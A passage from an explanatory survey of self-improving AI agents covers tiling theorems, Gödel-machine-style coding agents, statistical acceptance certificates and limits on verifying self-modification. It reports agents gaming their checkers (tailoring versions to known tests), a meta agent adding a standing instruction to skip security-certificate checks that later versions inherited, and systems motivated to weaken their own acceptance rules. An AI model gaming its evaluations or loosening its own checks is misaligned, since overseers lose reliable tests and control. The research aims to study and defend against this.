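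A policy assigns an action to each observation, and anything in the agent's memory counts as part of the observation. Some actions modify the policy by fixing its response to certain observations. For example, on a dry Monday the reservoir program can install an instruction to open the gate fully when the flood alarm sounds. Every such action has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but modifies nothing, such as a fake installation.

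The effective policy is found by replacing every modification with its harmless imitation and writing the results directly into the policy. In the example, the program only imitates installing the instruction on Monday, but still opens the gate fully at the alarm. It behaves the same outwardly without ever rewriting itself. Demski and colleagues must assume that this procedure always ends in a single definite policy, which excludes endless loops of modifications and any modification that might fail.

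Under the policy fairness assumption, two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. Any self-modifying policy therefore has the same expected utility as its effective policy, which contains no self-modification. So no self-modifying policy can be strictly better than all the others, and UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers one.

The agent may still rewrite itself when doing so doesn't change its expected utility, as in the similar proof by Everitt and colleagues.

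Demski and colleagues find their own result unsatisfying. UDT 1.1 chooses everything in one calculation, so the agent never has to rely on a decision it will make later. A real agent can't work out its response to every possible observation in advance. The reservoir program, for example, has to do new calculations when the alarm sounds, and Vingean reflection is supposed to explain how it could rely on them before it knows the results.

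### Trust in choices not yet made

UDT 1.0 is a better model for this purpose, because it makes each choice separately and can be uncertain about the others. But an agent that coordinates badly has a good reason to rewrite itself. In the button problem, a UDT 1.0 agent should turn itself into a UDT 1.1 agent. Any theorem for UDT 1.0 has to exclude such cases.

The first theorem assumes policy coordination, which means that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, each of its individual responses must also look at least as good to the agent as the agent's actual response. The button problem violates this assumption because pressing green both times is the better policy, but pressing green can look worse to the agent in each round.

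If we also assume policy fairness, the effective version of the agent's policy is exactly as good as the policy itself. By policy coordination, each response in the effective version is then at least as good as the agent's actual response. The effective version contains no self-modifications, so no self-modification can be strictly best.

Demski and colleagues doubt that this explains trust at all. They write that the agent trusts itself because of "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good". The agent's decision procedure plays almost no part in the proof.

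Their next theorem replaces policy coordination and policy fairness with five assumptions that refer to the agent's reasoning. In the reservoir example, they are:

- *Limited self-modification.* Each modification fixes the response to exactly one other observation, and the response it fixes is not a further modification.
- *Fine-grained fairness.* Installing the instruction is worth as much as pretending to install it, on the supposition that the program will open the gate fully at the alarm anyway.
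- *Faith in joint argmax.* Some pair of actions, one for Monday and one for the alarm, has the highest expected utility. The program must expect at least this much if it takes the best Monday action and its response to the alarm is "whatever belongs to the best pair", even though it may not know which response that is.
- *Action coordination.* The program is certain that the response to the alarm that looks best by itself also belongs to the best pair in which Monday's action is an ordinary one.
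- *Knowledge of decision procedure.* The program is certain that it will respond to the alarm with whatever action UDT 1.0 rates highest, though it need not know which action that will be.

The proof compares installing the instruction with the best ordinary action on Monday:

1. By fine-grained fairness, installing the instruction is worth the same as pretending to, on the supposition that the program will open the gate fully at the alarm.
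2. This can't be worth more than the best pair of responses whose Monday action is an ordinary one.
3. By faith in joint argmax, that pair is worth no more than the best ordinary Monday action, on the supposition that the response to the alarm is whatever belongs to the best pair.
4. By action coordination, the program can replace this supposition with "the response to the alarm is whatever looks best by itself".
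5. By knowledge of decision procedure, the program is already certain of this, so the supposition changes nothing. What remains is the value of the best ordinary action on Monday.

So installing the instruction is never strictly better. The program concludes this from a general description of how it will choose, without knowing whether it will open the gate fully. Demski and colleagues think they are now in a better position because the agent reasons about its decision procedure.

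### What the theorem still assumes

Faith in joint argmax is a strong requirement. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They think it almost violates the idea behind Vingean reflection, since the agent doesn't need to know its later action but has to estimate that action's value as accurately as if it did.

The assumption also rules out one of the most natural reasons to install the instruction. Suppose the program expects a utility of 0.80 if it opens the gate fully at the alarm, but only 0.75 from "whatever I then calculate to be best", because its calculations that night may be rushed. Fixing the response now would be sensible. The theorem doesn't show that the program should trust its later calculations in a case like this, because the assumption excludes the case. To that extent, the doubt about the first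 theorem also applies to this one.

The assumption can fail slightly without much harm. *Tiling Without Omniscience*, an unrefereed note, begins by showing this, and the result is easy to check from the steps above. The proof uses faith in joint argmax only in step 3, and the later steps are exact equalities. If the program's expectation falls short by at most ε, installing the instruction can therefore look better by at most ε. With the numbers above, the program could prefer the instruction by up to 0.05. To use this bound, the program still needs some way to know how large its error could be.

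The restriction to modifications that set the response to a single observation is also severe, since a new checker changes the responses to a huge number of observations. Demski and colleagues expect they can relax this restriction considerably, but not completely for agents that learn. If a change affects infinitely many later responses, the agent will never have seen all its consequences, so it can't learn from experience whether the change was good.

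The agent in the theorem also has to calculate expectations about its own expectations. Christiano et al. (2013) define a probability function that can represent such reasoning without contradiction, but no program can compute it. Logical induction is computable, but its early probabilities can be almost anything. That is a serious problem for UDT, because an updateless agent keeps acting on its earliest probabilities, which may give it absurd views about which commitments are wise.

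Demski and colleagues want the agent to treat the results of its own calculations as it treats the trial tosses, and to use them unless it has a good reason not to. But it isn't yet clear what counts as an observation when an agent learns something only by thinking. They describe a proposal by Sam Eisenstat that represents each change in a logical inductor's prices as an ordinary response to evidence, where the evidence is the inductor's new list of prices. They conjecture that this proposal, with some further conditions, will allow a more realistic theorem for UDT 1.0, but they have not proved one.

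Abram Demski has since given less priority to perfecting decision theory, according to his profile on the website of MATS, a research mentoring programme. He now studies trust between agents that do update on what they observe, which he considers somewhat closer to what happens in AI companies. In his model, one logical inductor represents human progress in science and philosophy and another represents the progress of AI, and he asks when one should trust the other.

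## How learned systems test changes to themselves

Learned systems usually accept a change because it scores well on tests, without proof that it is an improvement. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defends this approach by arguing that proofs of improvement are out of reach for current AI systems. A tool for running tests might help one coding agent and hinder another, depending on how each agent's language model was trained, and nobody can derive the tool's effect from axioms.

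### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that edits its own code. The agent is a Python program built around a large language model, and it starts with two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and editing files. The system goes through 80 rounds of the following steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents, which at first holds only the starting agent. Agents with high scores and few offspring have the best chances, but every agent has some chance.
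2. Following a fixed routine, the parent reads the logs of its own attempts at benchmark tasks and proposes one new feature for itself.
3. The parent writes the feature into its code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks, and 50 more if it can still edit code. On one of the two benchmarks, the best agents go on to 200 tasks.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored below its parent. Otherwise the system discards it.

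Step 5 keeps every working version in the archive, whether or not it is an improvement, so a bad change wastes only the effort of testing it. This proved useful because the line of agents that led to the best one had two dips in score, and a rule that accepted only improvements would have ended the line at the first dip. The reservoir program needs a stricter rule because it controls a single valve, and keeping the old version wouldn't stop a bad new one from flooding the valley.

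On SWE-bench Verified, a set of tasks from Python software projects, the starting agent solved 20.0% and the best later agent 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The techniques the agents learned included viewing files by line instead of whole, and making several attempts at a task and having a model choose among them. Zhang and colleagues checked whether the agents had merely adapted to their own tests. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent that had evolved there. The best agent from the Polyglot run improved less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% compared with the starting agent's 20.0%.

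Zhang and colleagues used the Verified version of SWE-bench because people had already removed its unsolvable tasks, but the filtering was incomplete. OpenAI audited 138 remaining problems that models often failed, and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026. These faults don't account for the rise from 20% to 50%, because the starting agent faced the same tests with the same language model, but they make it harder to tell how much of the rise comes from better programming rather than from satisfying these particular tests. The Polyglot results are better evidence on that question.

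### Good agents with poor descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine builds new agents mostly from high-scoring ones, on the assumption that an agent good at coding tasks will also be good at improving itself, since editing its own program is a coding task. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in the ICLR paper *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. They measured how closely the scores that guide two such systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, track the later success of an agent's descendants. The correlations were between 0.27 and 0.44, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. Some mediocre agents had more successful descendants than some high scorers did.

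The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by its whole clade, a biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. A clade's score is the number of tests its members have passed divided by the number they have taken. Suppose agent A passes 30 of 50 tests and its descendants pass 40 of 150, while agent B passes only 20 of 50 but its descendants pass 90 of 150. A's own score is higher, 60% to 40%, but B's clade scores higher, 55% to 35%, so the system would usually create the next agent from B. The choice includes some randomness, which gives agents with few test results a chance to be selected.

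The clade measure correlated with the descendants' success on the two benchmarks, at 0.63 and 0.78. On SWE-bench Verified, the system found an agent that solved 56.67% of the tasks, compared with 50% and 53.33% for the two earlier methods. It also used less than half their computing time.

Wang and colleagues also prove that a system that knew exactly how well each agent's best descendant would do could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. This makes sense because a Gödel machine's proof has to cover the effects of every later rewrite, which a benchmark score leaves out. But the theorem makes the strong assumptions that only the final agent's score counts, that tests are repeatable, and that searching for proofs uses no resources. The reservoir program doesn't meet the first two, because it gains or loses with every version it installs and can't rerun a flood. The estimate is also of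 little help in deciding on a brand-new version, which has no descendants yet.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) instead uses the archive to compare agents that attempted the same task and find out which of their traits are worth passing on.

### Rewriting the part that writes the changes

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent cannot edit the human-written routine that turns test logs into a proposal. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed this restriction in *Hyperagents*. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent and a meta agent, which edits the program, including its own code.

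Experimenters ran hyperagents on two tasks at once: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and writing reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. After 100 rounds, the median score on unseen papers rose from 0 to 0.710, though the starting agent scored 0 only because it gave its answers in the wrong format. The robot score rose from 0.060 to 0.372. When the experimenters froze the meta agent, the scores reached only 0 on the papers and 0.213 on the robot task.

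A transfer experiment shows more directly that the meta agent, the part that writes the changes, had improved. The experimenters took hyperagents from these runs, set them to grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, and froze the meta agent so that only the task agent could change. The score rose by 0.630 in 50 rounds, but did not rise with the original meta agent. Transferring only the new meta agent raised the score by 0.620, while transferring only the task agent raised it by 0.100, so nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent. During the earlier runs, it had built a record of past scores and a memory for conclusions. In one entry, it noted that an earlier correction had gone too far and made the reviewer accept 94% of papers.

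The evidence that such gains build on each other is weaker. Hyperagents that kept improving both parts in the new job reached 0.640 from a transferred start and 0.610 from scratch, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also showed no statistically significant improvement over a Darwin Gödel Machine whose fixed routine people had adapted to each job by hand. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

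An editable meta agent can also pass on harmful changes to later versions. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Roesner and Kohno gave benchmark tasks involving self-signed security certificates to a hyperagent. The meta agent responded by adding a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark.

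Dream-RSI, another system from 2026, edits the policy for exploring possible solutions but doesn't change the coding agent. According to *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), the system tests new policies on replays of its earlier searches and then uses the improved policy.

### Replacing the judge

All these systems prevent the agent from changing the test. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets part of the test change. It improves agents together with the evaluators that grade them, such as a program that writes research papers and a program that reviews them. The search is divided into epochs. During each epoch, one frozen reviewer grades every writer while rival reviewers develop. At the end of the epoch, the system compares all the reviewers on a fixed set of papers with real accept or reject decisions.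 A rival replaces the current reviewer only if it does better on these papers.

When the reviewer changes, the system deletes every score that depended on the old one. This avoids the mistake of the hedonistic reservoir program, which compared scores on different scales. If the system's estimate of each reviewer's accuracy on the fixed data is off by at most η, a new reviewer is at most 2η less accurate than the one it replaces. With η = 0.02, the system could replace a reviewer whose true accuracy is 0.80 with one whose true accuracy is 0.76, but no lower.

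On the DeepSWE coding benchmark, the system added a code reviewer to the usual tests and found an agent that solved 82.1% of unseen tasks, compared with 75.0% for the agent found by a search with a fixed evaluator. The acceptance rate for papers the system produced rose from 21.8% to 40.5%, but AI reviewers decided which to accept, so the increase is weaker evidence of the papers' quality.

| System | What it rewrites | What judges the result | What stays fixed |
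|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's tools and workflow | Score on a coding benchmark | Model weights, benchmark, proposal routine, rule for choosing parents |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The agent's code | Benchmark scores of the agent and its descendants | Model weights, benchmark, rule for choosing parents |
| Hyperagents | The agent's code and the meta agent | Scores on each job's tasks | Model weights, tasks, scoring, and (in the main experiments) the rule for choosing parents |
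| Dream-RSI | The exploration policy | Replays of earlier searches | The coding agent |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | Agents, meta agent and evaluators | The current evaluator for agents, labelled data for evaluators | Model weights, labelled data, the program that runs the scoring |

Only the Red Queen Gödel Machine revises a standard by which its agents are judged, and it does so under a second standard that it can't edit. In the reservoir example, the engineers would keep a file of past proposals, marked good or bad according to what happened, and install whichever checker's verdicts match those marks most often. The old checker plays no part in choosing its replacement. This is not circular as long as the marks are based on what the river did rather than on a checker's verdicts.

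Iacob and colleagues worry that a fixed file of examples limits how good an evaluator can become, so in some experiments they add papers that the old reviewer accepted. Later reviewers earn credit for rejecting these papers. The resulting reviewers were no longer more lenient towards papers by AI than towards papers by people. But the standard for choosing a reviewer now changes from epoch to epoch, and the change rests on the assumption that the added papers deserved rejection.

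### Useless changes that pass

When a test has a limited number of tasks, a useless change can score higher by luck. Suppose engineers run the current reservoir program and a proposed one on the same 50 simulated floods, and the two do equally well in 40. If the change is useless, each of the other 10 floods is like a coin toss. The new program then has a 386/1,024 chance, or about 38%, of winning at least six and being accepted by a rule that installs whichever program scores higher.

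A statistical test is stricter. It accepts the change only if a result at least this good would be unlikely under the null hypothesis that the new program is no better than the old one. If "unlikely" means a probability of at most 5%, the new program must beat the old one on at least 9 of the 10 floods. A useless change would do that about 1% of the time, but it would win on at least 8 floods slightly over 5% of the time.

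The 5% applies to a single test, and a self-modifying system runs many. Suppose it tests 100 useless changes, each with an independent 5% chance of passing. The probability that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%, and on average it accepts five. With only ten such tests, the probability of at least one error is still about 40%. If each accepted version becomes the basis for the next proposal, the errors stay in the system.

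An error budget limits the probability that the system will ever accept a useless or harmful change. The designers choose the limit, say 0.05, and divide it among the tests. The probability of at least one wrong acceptance is never more than the sum of the probabilities for each test, so the limit holds for the whole run even if the tests are not independent.

One way to divide the budget of 0.05 is to give each test half of what remains. The first test gets 0.025, the second 0.0125, and the tenth only 0.05/2¹⁰, or about 0.00005. At a level of 0.05, five wins without a loss are enough to accept a change, but the tenth test requires 15.

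### A certificate in place of a proof

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, build an acceptance rule from these ideas. They first published it in October 2025 and later revised it heavily. Let U(s) be the average score of version s on tasks drawn at random from some source. When the system opens its kth test, it has a present version sₖ and a candidate cₖ, and the null hypothesis is

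U(cₖ) − U(sₖ) ≤ 0.

On its kth test, the system accepts the candidate only with a certificate, which is a test result whose probability under the null hypothesis is at most αₖ, whatever happened earlier in the run. The levels αₖ must add up to no more than the budget δ. One schedule is αₖ = δ/[k(k + 1)], which falls more slowly than halving the level at each test. With δ = 0.05, the tenth test gets a level of about 0.00045, about nine times what it would get under halving.

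Their main certificate works like a bet. A gambler starts with $1 and stakes a fifth of her money on the candidate before each task. If only the candidate solves the task, her money grows by a fifth. If only the present version solves it, she loses a fifth, and otherwise nothing changes. If the candidate is no better than the present version, she can't expect to gain, and the probability that she ever reaches 1/α dollars is at most α. The system accepts the candidate when she reaches that amount. At a level of 0.05 she needs $20, which takes 17 wins if she never loses. The simpler test needs only five wins, but it allows only one look at the results, after a number of tasks fixed in advance. The gambler can check her money after every task and stop as soon as she has enough.

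The system can use any data to find a candidate, but it must then freeze the candidate and set aside αₖ from the budget before it reads the test data. Failed and interrupted tests still use up their share, and restarting the program must not restore the budget.

If every test follows these rules, the probability that the system ever accepts a change that is not an improvement is at most δ. This guarantee is a weaker form of soundness. With δ = 0.05, the system accepts only improvements in at least 95% of runs.

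The guarantee also depends on what Wu and colleagues call a protected verification layer, which contains the scoring program, the test data and the record of the budget. The system may rewrite anything outside this layer. A certificate issued under the old rules can't authorise a change to those rules, so the engineers would need a separate argument for the reservoir's new checker.

### What the certificates cost

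Wu and colleagues tested the rule on a numerical problem small enough that they could know the true value of every change. A program had to choose how finely to divide an interval when calculating integrals, and it went through 40 proposals in each of 2,000 runs. When it accepted whatever did better on eight sample tasks, 76.5% of the runs included at least one bad change. None did when it used certificates and a budget. This raised the final success rate only slightly, from 75.82% to 77.66%, and required about nine times as many test results. A plain 5% limit on each test, with no budget, also led to no errors here and needed fewer test results.

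In a second, artificial set of problems, the budget reduced the share of runs with an error from 3–4% to at most 0.2%. But almost all the errors it prevented were changes with no effect, which do no direct damage, and it also blocked good changes. When the largest available improvements were small, the system with a budget accepted an average of 0.32 real improvements per run, compared with 1.30 for the system without one. This is partly because of the size of the gambler's stake, which suits large improvements better than small ones.

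They also applied the rule to a network that classifies photographs. In the first test, the new version alone was right on 3,941 of 25,000 draws and the old version alone on 954, so the system installed the new one. It then trained further candidates from the new version and tested the one that had looked best during development. That candidate won 401 times and lost 405, so the system rejected it. This shows that the procedure can run from start to finish, but two decisions, one of them very easy, can't show that the error rate is right over a long run.

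In the revision, Wu and colleagues also no longer count some of the earlier cases as certified. In one of these, tests had found an average gain of about 2 percentage points, and the original figure labelled the change as accepted even though the published margins of error extended far below zero.

### Tolerating small losses

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, think that limiting the chance of ever accepting a bad change is too strict. Their rule, TRUST, relaxes this limit in two ways. First, its null hypothesis is that the candidate is worse than the present version by at least some margin ε, so passing the test shows that a change is not much worse, which is easier than showing that it is better. Second, the budget q limits the average share of bad changes among those the system accepts, rather than the chance of accepting any.

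Because the budget limits errors as a share of accepted changes, each acceptance allows later tests to be less strict. In the experiments, the budget q is 0.30 and a run has 30 rounds. Apart from some adjustments, the significance level for each test is 0.01 times one more than the number of changes accepted so far, so after four acceptances it has risen to 0.05. A language model adjusts the levels to give promising candidates more of the budget. The guarantee holds even if the model judges candidates badly, because it sets each level before the test and can't exceed the budget.

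Gao and colleagues tested the TRUST rule on two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark, using two language models and five runs of each combination. The system could edit its prompts, memory and workflow. When it accepted every change that scored higher, 45.6% of the accepted changes were not actual improvements, compared with 2.8% under TRUST. The largest drop in performance during a run averaged 5.0 percentage points without TRUST and 0.05 with it.

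The difference in final performance was much smaller. TRUST gained 24.8 points on average over the six combinations, while accepting every higher score gained 23.6 and finished ahead in two of the six. The latter rule accepted many bad changes but also several times as many good ones. Two versions of the rule by Wu and colleagues accepted only three changes in all their runs combined, but comparing them with TRUST is not quite fair because they guarantee much more. With these settings, TRUST allows up to 30% of accepted changes, on average, to lose 10 points or more, and smaller losses don't count against it.

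Five accepted changes that each lower the score by 5 points would lower it by 25 in total, yet none would count as an error under this definition. Statisticians who study updates to medical software call this accumulation of small losses bio-creep. It did not happen in the experiments, but the limit on the share of bad changes would not have prevented it.

### What the test data must be like

A certificate justifies a belief about the average score on tasks from a particular source, and only if the data meet certain conditions. Most importantly, the candidate must not have been fitted to the test. The Darwin Gödel Machine breaks this condition because each parent analyzes its results on the same tasks used to score its offspring. Its scores can therefore guide a search but can't serve as certificates.

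New tasks are hard to obtain, so both groups reuse data. Wu and colleagues drew their test photographs at random from a pool of 49,968, with new draws for each test. They prove that this is valid even when photographs repeat, but the conclusion covers only accuracy on that pool, not on photographs in general. Gao and colleagues want to draw conclusions about new tasks, so they assume that reuse inflates a candidate's results by no more than a fixed amount, and correct for it. They cannot determine the right amount from the data. In one of their settings, 23% of accepted changes were not improvements when no correction was applied, and a large correction reduced that share to zero.

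The test must also examine what the system will actually adopt. Certifying that one trained network is better doesn't establish that its training method is better, since another run of the same method might produce a worse network. To certify a method, the engineers have to run all of it many times and treat each run as one observation. The same applies to a new meta agent, which produces other agents. Certifying a change to the improvement procedure therefore takes far more computation than certifying a change to the agent that does the work.

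Getting enough data is already a problem for the reservoir. Wu and colleagues give a formula for the number of paired tests that is enough for one simple kind of certificate. If the new program successfully handles 5 percentage points more floods than the old one, about 7,200 floods are enough to detect the improvement with at least 80% probability at a significance level of 0.05. For the tenth test under their schedule, about 13,100 are enough. Fewer may sometimes do, but no river provides thousands of floods to test on, so the engineers have to simulate them. The certificate then justifies believing that the new program does better in the simulator, but the engineers need other evidence that the simulator behaves like the river.

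## What automatic acceptance tests cannot guarantee

The theorem by Moser and colleagues, which has a short proof, shows that no checker can always give a verdict and be both sound and complete, approving every improvement and nothing else. This would hold even if the engineers' simulator matched the river perfectly and they could run it as often as they liked.

### A proposal that consults the checker

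The proof uses a very simple true score. A program scores 1 if, when it starts with the input 0, it eventually stops and outputs 1. Otherwise it scores 0, even if it runs forever. Let the present program p be one that outputs 0, so any program that scores 1 is an improvement. The proposed program q works as follows:

1. It runs the checker on the proposal to replace p with q.
2. If the checker accepts, q outputs 0.
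3. If the checker rejects, q outputs 1.

If the checker accepts q, then q scores 0 and is no better than p, so the checker is not sound. If the checker rejects q, then q scores 1 and the checker has missed an improvement, so it is not complete.

The program q needs a description of itself to carry out the first step, and Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such programs exist. The proof also requires the checker to stop. If the checker could run forever, q might wait forever for a result and score 0 without ever being approved. The reservoir's engineers need a checker that stops anyway, because they need an answer before the flood season.

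The proof works for any score that depends only on what a program does, as long as some program can score higher than another. In the reservoir example, q could control the valve well if the checker rejects it and hold the valve shut if the checker accepts it.

Moser and colleagues also consider an easier task. A search program receives a list of proposals and must return an improvement if the list contains one. It may even read the code that generates the list. This time, the first proposal calculates what the search program will return, then outputs 0 if the program returns that proposal and 1 otherwise. Every other proposal is a copy of p. If the search program returns the first proposal, that proposal is no better than p. If it returns anything else, or nothing, the first proposal is an improvement that it has missed.

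### Coin tosses, secrecy and proofs

Even a checker made unpredictable by coin tosses cannot both always stop and give the right verdict on every pair of programs with a probability of at least 2/3. A checker that always stops can make only a limited number of tosses for any one pair, so another program could try every possible sequence and choose the more likely verdict. If the checker met the 2/3 condition, that program would always be right without tossing coins, which is impossible. Statistical certificates don't conflict with this result, because they limit wrong acceptances without promising to accept every improvement.

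Keeping the checker's code secret may stop a particular proposer from writing q, but q still exists. The protection also weakens as the proposer learns which proposals the checker accepts. A checker that changes after each proposal has the same problem, because for every state it can be in, some proposal defeats it.

A checker can be sound if it gives up completeness, for example by accepting only changes that come with a proof in a fixed, sound system. But it then misses infinitely many improvements, for a reason separate from the Löbian obstacle. A computer could list every pair of programs that such a checker would accept by generating all possible proofs one after another, but no computer can list every pair in which the second program is better. A complete list of improvements would eventually confirm, for any program that never outputs 1, that it never will. Anyone could then find out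 whether a program ever outputs 1 by running it while watching the list, but no algorithm can settle this question for all programs. The checker must therefore miss infinitely many improvements, because if it missed only finitely many, engineers could complete its list by adding them by hand.

### How much a worst-case theorem shows

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics is classical. Their result about single verdicts is close to Henry Rice's 1953 theorem that no program can decide any nontrivial question about the behaviour of all programs. They claim the application to self-improvement as their own, including the explicit construction of q and the result about search.

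The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every possible proposal, but it doesn't establish how often a good checker makes mistakes. Similarly, no program can decide for all programs whether they stop, yet programmers often prove that their own programs do. Every checker that always stops makes infinitely many mistakes, because if there were only finitely many, engineers could correct them with a list of exceptions and get the perfect checker that the theorem rules out. But these mistakes may still be a tiny share of its verdicts, and the reservoir's search routine is unlikely to write q by accident.

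The risk is greater when the proposer can learn about the checker. The program q causes trouble because it can compute the verdict in advance, and a proposer can get some of the same information by querying the checker, recording its past verdicts or reading its comments. An agent that learns which floods the checker simulates can write a version that does well only in those floods, and it doesn't need the recursion theorem to do so. Designers could prevent this by giving the proposer no feedback, but systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine use feedback to find improvements.

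### Six tasks and a time limit

Engineers usually stop a test after a fixed time. Moser and colleagues show that time limits and a finite list of proposals restore both guarantees, but for a different score. A program's timed score is 1 if it outputs 1 within T steps and 0 otherwise. A search program can run the current program and up to B proposals for T steps each, then return the first proposal with a higher timed score. If generating the proposals also has a time limit, the search always stops. Any proposal it returns raises the timed score, and it finds such a proposal if the list contains one.

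The earlier trick now fails because q would have to run the whole search within its own time limit. With a limit of 1,000 steps and 50 proposals, the search may have to simulate 51,000 steps. So q runs out of time and its timed score is 0.

A finite search can still take too long. The same method can calculate a valve program's exact average score in a simulator with finitely many actions and observations, if all the probabilities and rewards are known fractions. But with ten possible inflows a day for 30 days, the checker might have to follow 10³⁰ histories. In practice it would test only a sample of them, with some risk of error.

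The guarantees also don't prevent the true score from falling. In an example based on a construction by Moser and colleagues, a program solves six tasks correctly but takes slightly too long on each. Every update makes the program's solution to one task fast enough to count but breaks its solution to another.

| Version | Solved in time | Solved late | Failed | Timed score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
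| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| First update | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Second update | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Third update | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The checker accepts all three updates because each one does raise the timed score. The true score falls from 6 to 3, although nobody tried to deceive the checker and none of the programs refers to itself.

If a late answer is worthless, as a valve setting may be after a flood, the timed score is the right one and the third update is the best version. The fall is a real loss only if the time limit was meant to save testing time. Engineers can detect such a loss by occasionally repeating the tests with a longer limit. Moser and colleagues leave open how fast losses could grow if the proposer adapted to the schedule of longer tests. Their example is extreme, because the original program fails every timed test even though it can solve every task.

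A good score before deployment may not be enough, because a developer's tests can miss problems that appear only in longer use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in new ways that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from these failures, and added monitoring of whole runs before it restored limited access. This case doesn't show that a series of updates had made the model worse.

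### Changes that leave a system unable to learn

A test score is useful only if it is evidence of how a system will perform on new cases. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) ask when a system's changes to itself can stop its test scores from being such evidence. They assume that all examples come independently from one fixed source and mostly analyse one kind of modification at a time.

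Suppose the reservoir program predicts that a storm will cause a flood whenever a polynomial in the snow depth is positive. A polynomial of degree d can change sign up to d times, so it can fit any pattern of floods in d + 1 storms with different snow depths. If the program has 20 records and keeps raising the degree, it can fit them all by degree 19, even if someone had labeled the storms by tossing a coin, so the perfect fit would be no evidence about the next storm.

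The VC dimension of a family of predictors is the largest number of examples for which the family can fit every possible pattern of labels. In this example it is d + 1. By a standard theorem, a family is learnable with enough examples from any source of data only if its VC dimension is finite. Wang, Dorchen and Jin apply this theorem to all the predictors that a system could reach by modifying itself. The guarantee still holds if and only if this whole collection has a finite VC dimension.

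Checking each version separately isn't enough. A single fixed predictor has a VC dimension of 0 because it gives only one pattern of answers, but a system that can replace its predictor with any other can fit every pattern.

The result that useful-looking changes can destroy learnability needs stronger assumptions. The system must always be able to increase its capacity without fitting the existing data worse, and its utility function must include a bonus for increasing capacity. Designers may have no reason to include this bonus, but a system can lose learnability without it if nothing limits its capacity. Learnability is also a very demanding guarantee, since it has to hold for every possible source of data. Large neural networks can memorise random labels and still predict well on many real problems, so a system without the guarantee may still learn.

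To keep the guarantee, Wang, Dorchen and Jin propose accepting a new version only if it meets two conditions. It must reduce the error on separate validation data by a margin that covers sampling error plus an extra amount τ, and its predictors must belong to a fixed family whose VC dimension is below a cap. With high probability, each accepted change then lowers the true error rate by at least τ. If the error rate starts at 20%, the best possible rate is 5%, and τ is one percentage point, the system can accept at most 15 changes.

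An automatic acceptance test works only if the system can't weaken the test's rule. The system could have a reason to raise the rule's cap, because a higher cap might let it accept changes that look useful. Wang, Dorchen and Jin suggest making the rule unchangeable, enforcing it from outside, or protecting it with another rule of the same kind. They say they have not fully solved the problem of how to protect the last rule in such a chain.

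### Harmful changes accepted and safe ones refused

An error budget can limit the risk from a long run of changes. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) asks whether a checker can keep its total risk finite while accepting safe changes without end. Let δₙ be the probability that it accepts the nth change if that change is harmful, and aₙ the probability that it accepts the change if it is safe. The two goals require the sum of all δₙ to be finite and the sum of all aₙ to be infinite.

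The main theorem concerns a checker that decides from certain measured features of a change. Scrivens assumes that harmful changes can have any combination of features that safe ones have, and that the amount of overlap doesn't change over time. He then shows that

aₙ ≤ C · δₙ^β,

where C is a constant and β is between 0 and 1. A checker that accepts very few harmful changes must therefore also refuse most safe ones. If δₙ is at most c/nᵖ for some constant c and some p greater than 1, the sum of the aₙ is finite, so the system eventually stops accepting changes. The proof doesn't cover some slower schedules, such as 1/(n ln² n), under which a checker might meet both requirements.

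Scrivens also calculates the best possible result over a fixed number of changes when features are normally distributed. Suppose the checker gives each change a single score, and safe changes score one standard deviation higher on average than harmful ones. If the checker accepts only one in a million harmful changes on average, it can accept at most about 87 in a million safe ones. Scrivens compares this with a verifier that accepts no harmful changes and half of the safe ones, or 500,000 in a million.

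The gap depends heavily on how well the score separates the two groups. If their averages are five standard deviations apart instead of one, the same formula gives about 597,000 safe changes, more than the verifier accepts. When the overlap comes from random measurement error, the engineers can get this separation by averaging 25 independent measurements, which reduces the error to a fifth. Similarly, the statistical certificates of Wu and colleagues can keep accepting good changes under stricter limits if each test uses more data. More data doesn't help if the features don't distinguish harmful changes from safe ones. Scrivens reports separations below 0.1 standard deviations in three physical systems.

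His verifier accepts any change that is small enough. Suppose the reservoir's present settings keep the water at least 2 metres below the top of the dam in every flood on a list, and each unit of change to the settings can raise the water by at most half a metre. Any change smaller than 4 units will then keep the water below the top of the dam in all of those floods.

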